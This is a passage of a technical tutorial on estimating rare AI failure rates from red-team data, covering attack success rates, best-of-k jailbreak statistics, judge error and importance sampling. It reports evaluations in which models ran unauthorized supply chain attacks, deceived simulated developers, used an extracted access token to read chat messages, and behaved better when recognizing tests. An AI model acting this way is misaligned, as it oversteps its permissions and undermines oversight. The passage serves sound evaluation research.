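Attacks can also succeed more easily in a test environment than in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and asked models to take control of the research systems in it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion.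 A real company's staff might have noticed the intrusion early and stopped it.

In the same test, a misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had disabled their safeguards. The 100% success rate therefore reflects a different starting position, policy and events after each action than a deployment rate would, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

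### A policy that differs from the deployed one

Developers often test a model without the filters and monitors used in deployment. Suppose deployment includes a filter that prevents 90% of catastrophes after either action and leaves ordinary returns unchanged. The fast action is then slightly better in deployment, with a value of about +8.0 compared with +7.9 for the careful action. A test without the filter gives −10 for fast and +7 for careful, even if the evaluator corrects perfectly for the share of hostile users.

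OpenAI ran one set of adversarial workplace tasks with and without a written policy on when the model should ask the user for confirmation. Users of the product get this policy by default. The policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it, so a correction factor measured on one model would be wrong for the other.

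Changing the model version has the same effect as removing a filter. Red-team episodes from last month's model estimate that model's action values, and retraining may have changed some of them a lot and others not at all.

A model that recognizes a test and behaves better in it is harder to classify. It can be described as following the same policy in different states, because the policy responds to cues that reveal the test. But the states with those cues do not occur in deployment, and the lists of returns for the states that do occur stay empty. The model can also be described as following a different policy during the test. Under either description, the average does not estimate the deployment value.

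### What an attack success rate estimates

Red teams usually summarize their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two such rates are comparable. They treat the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only relative to a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as a success, which goals attackers have and how often, and what methods and resources they may use. It has the same role as the stated policy and distribution of situations in the definition of p.

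Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately, which they call measurement validity. In their example of incoherence, 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the old one. A larger trial cannot make this comparison fair, because the two rates cover different lengths of time.

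Their main case concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues had compared two methods on the language model Llama 2 13B. One appends an optimized string of characters to the request, and scored 31% with one answer per request. The other scored 89%, but generated 392 answers per request under various settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one.

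If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For q = 1% and k = 392, this is 98%. A method that succeeds once in 100 attempts can therefore score higher on this measure than one that succeeds 31 times in 100 on the other. (The scoring model makes the real calculation slightly different, but Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own experiments that it lowered the rate only modestly.)

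In a repeat of the experiment with many answers per setting, the single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts varied widely. This can happen because the formula applies to each request separately. The single-attempt average is 20% if one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, and it stays at 20% after 49 attempts. The average is also 20% if every request succeeds 20% of the time, but then 49 attempts raise it to almost 100%.

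They then tested a baseline anybody could use, repeating the plain request 50 times at a setting that makes answers very random. On Llama 2 7B, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different automated judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a new method ought to beat repetition by a clear margin before anyone calls it effective.

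This also limits how well a published rate can be used to estimate the success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI reports that attackers who hide instructions in web pages and other material succeeded against GPT-6 Astra at least once in 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. If all scenarios were equally hard, the average success rate per attempt would be about 0.6%. If attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, it would be 8.5%. Any average between these is possible, so the 15-attempt rate alone leaves the single-attempt rate uncertain by a factor of about 14.

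The correct rate depends on how many attempts a user gets. The 15-attempt rate applies to an attacker who can try 15 times without consequence, and the single-attempt rate applies to a user who encounters the same situation once by accident. In the running example, fast fails with 20% of hostile users who try once and would fail with 67% of those who could try five times. The deployment value depends on how many of each there are.

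### Requests and judges

A coherent comparison can still rest on bad measurements. In the earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so a high success rate on such a list is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

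The judge who scores the answers introduces another error. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The expected attack success rate is then

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose α is 50% for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, the expected measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of successful attacks on the second model and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the expected measured rate is 46%. The models look different, although only the judge's mistakes differ. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore advise testers to report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each method of attack.

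False alarms distort the estimated catastrophe rate far more in deployment data than in red-team data. Suppose a judge catches 90% of catastrophes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary episodes. In the red-team sample for the fast policy, where the true rate is 10%, the judge flags 9.9% of episodes, which is close enough for most purposes. In deployment, where the true rate is 0.02%, it flags about 1.02%, or 51 times the true rate. Nearly all of those flags are false alarms, and checking the judge's accuracy on red-team episodes gives little warning of this.

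### Stopping at the first failure

Testers often stop when they find a failure, since they have then achieved what they set out to do. If the failure came on attempt N, it seems natural to report a rate of 1/N. This estimate is too high on average. The first failure falls on attempt n with probability q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected estimate is

Σ (1/n) · q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = q · ln(1/q)/(1 − q).

When the true failure rate is 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7%. Much of the excess comes from the roughly one campaign in ten that finds a failure within its first ten attempts. These campaigns account for about 61% of the average.

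The inflation gets worse as failures get rarer. For *fast* in deployment, where the true failure rate is one in 5,000, the average estimate is 8.5 times too high, which corresponds to a value of −160. The greedy agent ended up with the same average because it also stopped collecting returns from *fast* after the first catastrophe.

Testers can remove the bias by continuing to the second failure. If it comes on attempt N, then 1/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of q. The second failure falls on attempt n with probability (n − 1)q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻², and multiplying by 1/(n − 1) leaves q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻², which sums to q over n ≥ 2. If the second failure comes on attempt 180, the estimate is 1/179, or about 0.56%.

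Testers who stop at failure number r, with r at least 2, should report (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of attempts. This leaves out the final attempt, which had to be a failure under the stopping rule. For a true rate of 1%, the relative error of this estimate is about 190% with two failures and about 19% with 30. With 30 failures, the simple ratio 30/N is only about 3% too high on average. Fixing the number of attempts in advance also avoids the bias.

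Stopping early can be sensible if the rule depends on precision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. For rare failures, such a rule can't rely on the ordinary standard error, because it is zero after any run without failures.

### Reports that contain only successes

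A collection of successful attacks alone can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the number of attempts. Twenty transcripts of failures may come from 40 attempts or 40,000, and the transcripts look the same either way. They still prove that the failures are possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues exclude red teaming with that purpose from their criticism.

Leaving out campaigns that found no failures causes a similar error, even when each published campaign reports all its attempts. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% per attempt and many teams make 100 attempts each. About 9.5% of the teams find at least one failure. If only those teams publish, their average reported rate is about 1.05%, more than ten times the true rate.

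The choice of test prompts can favour one model over another. For example, two equally robust models might each fail on their own random 10% of prompts. If testers run both models on the prompts that broke the older one, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails 10% of the time, so the newer model seems ten times as safe.

OpenAI acknowledges an effect of this kind in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so it is less likely that Astra merely learned to refuse familiar attacks, but the comparison is still unfair to the older models.

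### Failures that testers miss

All these selection effects make failures look more common than they are in deployment. Red-teaming can also make failures look rarer, because testers look for the failures they can imagine. Suppose the fast policy also causes a catastrophe in one out of 2,000 episodes with ordinary users, through a routine request that no tester thinks to make. The true p is then about 7×10⁻⁴, and the policy's value is about −60. A red team that tests only hostile behaviour would still estimate the value at −10, even after correctly adjusting for the share of hostile users in deployment.

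Adding ordinary episodes to the test helps, but slowly. If 500 of the 1,000 episodes in a red-team test are ordinary, there is a 78% chance that none of those 500 shows the failure.

GPT-6 Astra's results may contain an example. In one test, OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut through infrastructure outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when OpenAI simulated how Astra would handle 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own employees, an automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour. In one, the model was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read chat messages.

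GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, received 73 such flags on the same tasks. It showed no misconduct on the planted-shortcut test, and its misconduct on ordinary work fell by roughly half. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different kinds of misconduct. OpenAI notes that a zero on the shortcut test gives limited evidence about other tasks.

Tests can also fail to match deployment because testers have less time or computing power than users. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what the most capable agents can do. If users let an agent work longer than testers did, some failures that require long sequences of actions may appear only after release.

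### The 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models carry out unauthorized supply chain attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

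Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. The 29.2% comes from a starting situation that few users put a model in. OpenAI describes simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of those failed attempts.

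The wording of the task made a large difference. In the figures OpenAI published before AISI's post, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If nine in ten deployment tasks had the explicit wording, the combined rate would be about 1.6%. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why the first figure is 12% and the later one 29.2%, so it is unclear whether the set-up, the model version or the definition of an attack changed.

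The tested policy also differed from the deployed one. AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off the classifiers that would normally block this activity. OpenAI says the same choice in an earlier AISI test was meant to measure the model's underlying capability. That is a reasonable aim, but the result applies to the model without its usual protection.

The simulation also determined what happened after each action. Other language models produced the responses to everything Astra did, including those of the developers it tried to deceive. Real developers might be harder or easier to fool.

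Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which AISI regards as the main limitation of the test. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence about real software. However, OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. Discarding every run in which Astra mentions a simulation could therefore remove some runs that are relevant to its behavior in real environments.

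The comparison between the models avoids some of these problems because AISI used the same kind of simulation for all three. But Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It then received an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Help Net Security reports that the two older models never asked. The automated reply may therefore have raised Astra's rate without affecting theirs, and a user who answered "no" might have lowered it.

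## Reweighting red-team episodes to match deployment

The red-team average for fast is −9,991, while its deployment value is −10. The gap arises only because hostile users are more common in the test, so an evaluator who knows both frequencies can remove it by giving each red-team episode a suitable weight. This method is called importance sampling. It draws samples from one distribution and weights them so that their average estimates an expectation under another. The distribution sampled from is called the proposal distribution, which here is the red-team distribution.

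### The weight of an episode

Let P_dep(x) be the probability of an episode x in deployment and P_test(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be whatever the evaluator wants to average, such as the return, or a score of 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The deployment average is

Σ P_dep(x) · f(x) = Σ P_test(x) · [P_dep(x)/P_test(x)] · f(x).

The ratio in brackets is the weight, w(x). The right-hand side is the expected value of w(x) · f(x) for an episode drawn from the test, so the average of w(x) · f(x) over the test episodes is an unbiased estimate of the deployment average. An episode that is 500 times as common in the test as in deployment has a weight of 1/500.

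The derivation divides by P_test(x), so it requires coverage, meaning that every episode that contributes to the deployment average must have some chance of occurring in the test. The test must be able to produce every catastrophe to estimate p, but it can omit safe episodes. Estimating an action value requires the safe episodes too, because their returns also count.

Reweighting an episode x doesn't require computing all of P_dep(x), which would include the physics of every skid. The weight is the ratio of the episode's probability in deployment to its probability in the test. Both probabilities are products of the same kinds of factors, so any factor that the test leaves unchanged cancels.

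| What the test changes | What cancels | Weight of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | The policy and every event after the start | P_dep(s₀)/P_test(s₀) |
| The policy | The starting situation and the environment's responses | Product of π_dep(a given s)/π_test(a given s) over all steps |
| The environment's responses | The starting situation and the policy | Product of the ratios of response probabilities over all steps |

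If a tester changes only the starting state or the policy, the evaluator doesn't need the probabilities of the physics. If the tester also changes how the environment responds, the evaluator needs the response probabilities only for the part that changed. For example, if a tester controls when pedestrians step out but leaves the car's mechanics alone, the weight contains the pedestrians' probabilities but not those of the mechanics.

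### A thousand weighted episodes

Hostile users account for one in 1,000 deployment episodes and half of the red-team episodes. Episodes with hostile users therefore have a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and episodes with ordinary users have a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

Of 1,000 red-team visits to fast, about 100 end in a catastrophe, all with hostile users. The weighted estimate of p is then 0.002 × 100/1,000, or 2×10⁻⁴, which equals the deployment probability. Its relative error is √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. The relative error from 1,000 ordinary deployment episodes is 224%, and plain sampling would need about 555,000 episodes to reduce it to 9.5%.

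The action-value estimates also become more precise, with a standard error of about 2 points instead of 45 for fast and about half a point for careful. Since the two values are 17 points apart, 1,000 red-team visits to each action are enough to rank them correctly almost every time.

### A wrong share and a missing failure

The weights depend on the share of hostile users in deployment, which the red team did not measure. The same 1,000 episodes give very different estimates depending on the share assumed.

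| Hostile users in deployment | Estimate of p | Value of fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2×10⁻³ | −190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2×10⁻⁴ | −10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2×10⁻⁵ | +8 |

The computed relative error of p is 9.5% in every row because it reflects only the randomness of the test. An evaluator who is unsure what share of users is hostile can at least report the break-even point. The red-team data are enough to establish that Fast has a positive value if fewer than one user in 2,000 is hostile.

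The share of hostile users can be estimated from deployment logs. About 100 of 100,000 logged episodes involve hostile users, which gives the share a relative error of 10% and the estimate of p a combined error of about 14%. The logs don't have to contain any catastrophes, and they can come from an older version of the agent if it attracted the same users. The labels have to be very accurate, though. A classifier that finds every hostile user but also flags 1% of ordinary users would put the share at 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the value of fast at about −210.

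A second problem is harder to detect. Suppose fast also fails with ordinary users, once in 10,000 episodes, so that the true p is 3×10⁻⁴ and the true value is about −20. There is a 95% chance that this failure never occurs in the red team's 500 or so ordinary episodes, in which case the estimate stays near 2×10⁻⁴ with the same narrow error bar. If the failure occurs once, its weight of 1.998 adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is nearly seven times the true p, and the estimated value drops to about −210.

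The weighted average is still unbiased, but its true relative error is 149%, hardly better than the 183% from 1,000 plain episodes. The red team made hostile failures easy to measure, but it also halved the number of ordinary episodes and nearly doubled the weight of each.

### Self-normalised weights and effective sample size

The estimator so far divides the weighted sum by the number of episodes. This is ordinary importance sampling. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

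estimate = Σ w(x) · f(x) / Σ w(x).

If the sample is a single episode with an ordinary user and a return of +10, the ordinary estimate is 19.98, which is higher than any possible return, while the self-normalised estimate is 10. The self-normalised estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns. It also works when the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels.

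In exchange, the self-normalised estimate is biased. With one episode, it equals that episode's return whatever the weight, so its expected value is −9,991, the uncorrected red-team average. Elvira (2018) notes that this bias quickly vanishes as the sample grows.

With 1,000 episodes, neither the ordinary nor the self-normalised estimate is always more accurate. The relative error of p for fast is 11% with self-normalising and 9.5% without it. For the value of careful, self-normalising reduces the standard error from 0.53 to 0.45 points. If the testers run exactly 500 episodes with each kind of user, the weights add up to 1,000 and the two estimates are identical. The relative error of p then falls to 8.9%, because the mix of users no longer varies by chance.

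Effective sample size is a common check on the weights. Elvira traces it to a ratio of two variances, that of plain Monte Carlo and that of the weighted estimate. In practice, evaluators usually compute it from the weights alone:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes if all weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the 1,000 red-team episodes it is about 501, because the 500 hostile episodes have almost no weight.

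That figure is badly misleading for catastrophes. By the ratio of variances, these 1,000 episodes estimate p as precisely as about 555,000 plain ones. The formula uses only the weights, not the outcomes being averaged, so it doesn't reflect that all the catastrophes occur in the hostile episodes. The figure would still be 501 if the one-in-10,000 failure occurred with ordinary users instead, and the estimate of p would then be poor. A very low effective sample size is a good reason for concern, but a high one does not establish that the test covers the catastrophes.

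### Long episodes and per-step weights

When testers change something at every step, an episode's weight is a product with one factor per step, and the spread of the weights grows exponentially with the number of steps. The second moment, which is the average squared weight, measures this spread. The average weight is always 1, so a second moment of 1 means all weights are equal. The effective sample size is roughly the number of episodes divided by the second moment.

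Suppose an event has a 50% chance at every step in deployment, and testers raise it to 65%. Each step then multiplies the episode's weight by 0.5/0.65 = 0.77 if the event happens and by 0.5/0.35 = 1.43 if it does not. The second moment of this factor is about 1.0989. Over 100 independent steps it becomes 1.0989¹⁰⁰, or about 12,470, so a million episodes have an effective sample size of only about 80. A typical episode has a weight of about 0.01, and a few have weights large enough to bring the average up to 1.

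Importance sampling can even have infinite variance, as Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo*. In this example, the variance is infinite if episodes have no fixed length, end with the same probability after every step, and last more than about 11 steps on average. Long episodes are then common enough for the second moment of the weight to diverge.

Changing fewer steps limits the growth. A tester who intervenes at one step out of 100 leaves the other 99 factors in the weight at exactly 1. The direction of the changes also matters, because only the weights of catastrophic episodes affect the estimate of p. An ideal proposal would produce only catastrophic episodes, each with probability proportional to its probability in deployment. Every weight would then equal p, so a single episode of any length would give the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, but a good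 proposal approximates it.

For returns, evaluators can also weight each reward separately. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, so the reward after step t needs only the factors up to step t:

weighted return = Σ w₀ · w₁ · ... · w_t · R(t+1).

Per-step weighting is also unbiased, because the factors it leaves out average 1. In the example above, it reduces the second moment of the first reward's weight from 12,470 to about 1.1. The weight on a catastrophe at step 100 still includes all 100 factors, so per-step weights reduce the noise from ordinary rewards far more than the noise from late catastrophes.

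Temporal-difference learning avoids the long product, because each update needs the weight of only one step:

new V(s) = V(s) + η · (w · (R + γ · V(s′)) − V(s)).

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses this update for events that happen independently of the agent's actions, such as a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that overturns a robot. The paper assumes a simulator with one adjustable setting, the rate of the rare event. The evaluator needs to know only the true rate, not how the simulator works.

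If the rare event has a true rate of ε per step and a simulated rate of ε̂, a step with the event has a weight of ε/ε̂, and any other step has a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). For example, raising the rate from one in 10,000 steps to one in 100 increases the share of 100-step episodes with at least one event from 1% to 63%. Even the weight of a whole episode, which is the product of its step weights, then has a second moment of only about 2.7.

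The algorithm of Frank and colleagues starts with a simulated rare-event rate of one half in every state. During learning, it moves each rate toward the share of the state's value that comes from rare events, calculated from absolute values. For fast, the catastrophic part is −20 and the ordinary part about +10, so catastrophes would make up two-thirds of the simulated visits. Each catastrophe then contributes a weighted return of about −30 and each ordinary outcome about +30, and 1,000 visits give a standard error of 0.9 points. Frank and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, and they limit how close the simulated rate can get to 0 or 1 so that the simulation keeps producing both rare and ordinary steps.

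In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an opponent that learns which disturbances lead to failure. The agent's policy stays fixed, so it cancels from the importance weight. In a small grid world with moving lava, the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes. The plain average took 19,306 episodes to converge, while the adaptive method took 552. The reduction in simulated steps was smaller, from about 78,300 to 8,900, because the adaptive method's episodes were longer.

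### Learning from weaker agents where a strong one fails

A tester has to know which situations are dangerous before making them more common. This is difficult with a good agent because it rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that, after roughly 300,000 training episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its failures were too few to reveal a pattern. They were also all-or-nothing, without the graded danger score that subset simulation needs.

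Uesato and colleagues' solution was to use falls already recorded earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so that it could make predictions for the finished agent. This method, which they call a continuation approach, assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in related ways.

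The predictor does not have to get the overall failure rate right. If every prediction is ten times too high, the ranking of situations and the proposal distribution stay the same. This helps because a strong agent fails too few times for us to establish its overall failure rate.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid started from a random standing pose and failed if it fell. The testers chose only the track or the pose, so the weight is a single ratio and does not grow with the length of the episode.

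The first goal was to find any failure. The search drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one predicted to be most dangerous, and repeated until the agent failed. For the median agent, this took 5 driving episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 humanoid episodes, compared with 110,000. Uesato and colleagues report median reductions in episodes by factors of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid.

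A simpler search reran the starting situations that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid, but it found none for one agent, apparently because that agent had learned to handle those exact poses while still falling from others.

Estimating p requires a different proposal. Running only the most dangerous situation would find failures quickly but reveal nothing about the rest. Let f(x) now be the probability that the agent fails from start x. The variance of the weighted estimate depends on

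Σ P_dep(x)² · f(x)/P_test(x).

The variance of the reweighted estimate is smallest when P_test(x) is proportional to P_dep(x) · √f(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose two tracks are equally common in deployment, and the car crashes once in 100 runs on the first and once in 10,000 on the second. The best test then uses the first track ten times as often as the second, even though it is 100 times as likely to cause a crash.

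The square root appears because the same start can end well or badly. If the start fully determined the outcome, f(x) would be 0 or 1, the square root would change nothing, and the best test would use only starts that fail.

With a predictor in place of the true f, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a start from the deployment distribution and compute its predicted failure probability, f.
2. Keep the start with probability √f. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
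3. Run the agent from the kept start. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
4. After enough runs, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply it by the average of √f over a large sample of starts.

Only the third step requires running the agent. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the prediction is nonzero for every start that can fail.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true p in 95% of attempts. Driving took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it, while the humanoid took 15,000 with it and 510,000 without. The predictor reduced the humanoid's episodes by a factor of 34, which is substantial but far less than the factor of 3,100 for the search. The reduction is smaller because an estimate has to include all the dangerous poses in the right proportions,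 whereas a search can stop at the first one.

A factor of three is also a loose standard. For the fast policy, it would allow estimates of p from 6.7×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁴, which correspond to policy values from about +3 to −50.

The loose standard can still be enough to choose between policies. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues looked for the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. With plain sampling, 36 of the 50 had no failures by the end of the evaluation, so the evaluator could only have picked one of them at random. The method with the predictor found failures in the weak versions early and selected a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by plain sampling. Plain sampling had not caught up after 500,000 episodes. Robustness did not rise steadily during training, so the latest version wasn't a safe default either.

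In the running example, if fast fails with 20% of hostile users and one in 10,000 ordinary ones, the square-root rule puts hostile users in about 4% of the red team's episodes instead of half. Even then, the relative error of p after 1,000 episodes is about 110%, because most of the test has to consist of ordinary episodes, where failures are rare whatever the weights are.

### Proposals that miss a kind of failure

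The method's main risk is a predictor that rates a dangerous start as safe. The test then rarely uses that start, and the estimate is usually too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered all the important failures, because otherwise a few very large weights would have made the estimates vary widely. They could check this against the true failure rate, which they had measured with 20 million plain humanoid episodes. An evaluator who needs importance sampling normally has no such reference, and the estimates can look stable until the missing failure appears in the sample.

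This happened in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested a controller that balances an upright pendulum against random pushes. In the version with continuous pushes, the pendulum fell to the left or right in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. The paper's method learns a proposal that chooses the pushes step by step, and the pendulum's mechanics cancel out of the importance weight.

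With 50,000 episodes, the plain average was off by about 103% of the true rate. A single learned proposal underestimated the rate by about 51%, because it tended to find falls to one side only. Its error varied by only 2 percentage points across ten repetitions, so an evaluator would have had good reason to trust the result. The formal coverage condition held, because the proposal could in principle produce every push, but falls to the other side were too rare under it to appear in the sample.

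Two proposals trained together reduced the error to 10%, each specializing in one side. An episode's weight is then its deployment probability divided by the average of its probabilities under the two proposals. This requires at least as many proposals as there are kinds of failure, and how many kinds there are is unknown for most systems. Corso and colleagues also found in early trials that their methods failed when the testers had many variables to control at once.

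A more general precaution is defensive importance sampling, which takes some of the test episodes from the deployment distribution itself. If half come from there, no weight can exceed 2, so the relative error is at most about 1.4 times that of plain sampling with the same number of episodes. But if the other episodes miss some failures, defensive sampling finds them no faster than plain sampling does. Corso and colleagues found no benefit from it in the pendulum test, because the deployment episodes never contained a failure.

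*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a simulated four-legged robot fails when walking over bumps and hollows. At each step, a learned risk score made dangerous terrain more likely, and the simulator recorded the probability of the terrain it chose. The estimated failure rate, from 119,990 weighted runs, was 3.58×10⁻⁴. These runs produced at least 681 failures, compared with about 43 expected from plain sampling in the same number of runs.

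He and colleagues take several precautions that follow from the mathematics above. The simulator picks terrain uniformly when no available terrain scores above 0.3 for risk, so those steps add nothing to the spread of the weights. When it favours dangerous terrain, it still makes 1% of its choices uniformly, so every terrain remains possible. They use self-normalised weights to prepare training data, where a small bias is tolerable, and ordinary weights to estimate failure rates.

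The weighted estimate is a failure rate for terrain drawn evenly from 10,000 combinations of size, height and position. He and colleagues caution that such a pool may not match the physical world. If real ground has fewer deep hollows, the robot's failure rate there will differ, however precise the estimate is.

They also ran 50 weighted trials with a real robot arm that places a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The effective sample size was only 12.4. The interval comes from resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in any of them.

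### Human testers and classes of episodes

All these methods choose situations with a program that can compute the probability of each choice. That probability is rarely available for human testers. A tester who persuades a model to leak a password can't tell how likely they were to write exactly those messages, or how likely a user in deployment would be to write them. The weight is the ratio of these two probabilities, so it can't be calculated from the transcript. Automated attackers are easier to handle, since a language model assigns a probability to every text it generates.

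Human red-team data are still usable if the evaluator groups episodes into classes whose deployment shares are known. If class k makes up a share h(k) of deployment and the agent fails in a fraction f(k) of its episodes, then

p = Σ h(k) · f(k).

The red team estimates f(k), and h(k) comes from the deployment logs. The number of tests in each class affects the precision of the estimate but not its expected value. The earlier calculation with hostile and ordinary users used this method with two classes.

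The formula assumes that, within each class, tests fail as often as deployment episodes do, so it doesn't need exact probabilities. Suppose the testers are experts who make fast fail 20% of the time, but only one hostile user in ten is an expert. The other hostile users succeed 2% of the time, as the testers find when they use only well-known attacks.

| Class | Deployment share | Failures of fast in the test | Contribution to p |
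|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hostile users | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 2.0×10⁻⁵ |
| Other hostile users | 9 in 10,000 | 2% | 1.8×10⁻⁵ |
| Ordinary users | 99.9% | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The total is 3.8×10⁻⁵, so the value of fast is about +6. With a single hostile class and the experts' 20%, the estimate was −10. Finer classes make the assumption more plausible, but they leave fewer tests for each class. They also require shares that are harder to measure, such as the fraction of hostile users who are experts, which few companies could give.

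Sometimes it is enough to assume that the testers are at least as good at causing failures as real users of the same class. Their success rate is then an upper limit for that class, so using 20% for all hostile users may overstate the danger but will not understate it.

Evaluators can also make part of each episode's probability known when the testers are human. Before each session, a program draws a task at random from a written list and records the probability of drawing it. The tester then carries out the task however they choose. The weights correct for the choice of task, so the assumption of equal failure rates has to hold only within each task.

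The last row of the table is the weakest part of the estimate. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary episodes without a catastrophe show only that the failure rate with ordinary users is probably below 0.6%. Because ordinary users make up nearly all of deployment, their contribution to p could be as high as 0.6%, which would put the value of fast at about −590. Lowering that limit to the 3.8×10⁻⁵ contributed by hostile users would take about 79,000 ordinary episodes without a catastrophe.

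## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, which importance sampling requires. Evaluators with access to the probabilities can therefore estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, even if such an answer is too rare to appear in an ordinary test. It is harder to estimate how often harm occurs across all the prompts people send.

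### One prompt, many prompts and many users

In the terms used so far, the conversation up to the current point is the state, the response is the action and the model is the policy. The policy is usually random. At a setting called temperature 1, the program running the model draws each token with exactly the probability the model computed. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same response. With random sampling, one prompt may get 9,999 refusals and a single harmful answer.

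"The probability of a harmful output" can therefore mean several things. In the running example, one user in 1,000 is hostile, and hostile users cause fast to fail 20% of the time. If the agent is a language model, the 20% is an average over the prompts that hostile users write.

| What varies | What the evaluator has to state | Probability for fast |
|---|---|---|
| Only the response | The prompt and the sampling settings | Anything from 0 to 100% for one hostile prompt |
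| The prompt too | The distribution of prompts | 20% for hostile prompts |
| The user too | The share of attackers and how both groups behave | 2×10⁻⁴ |

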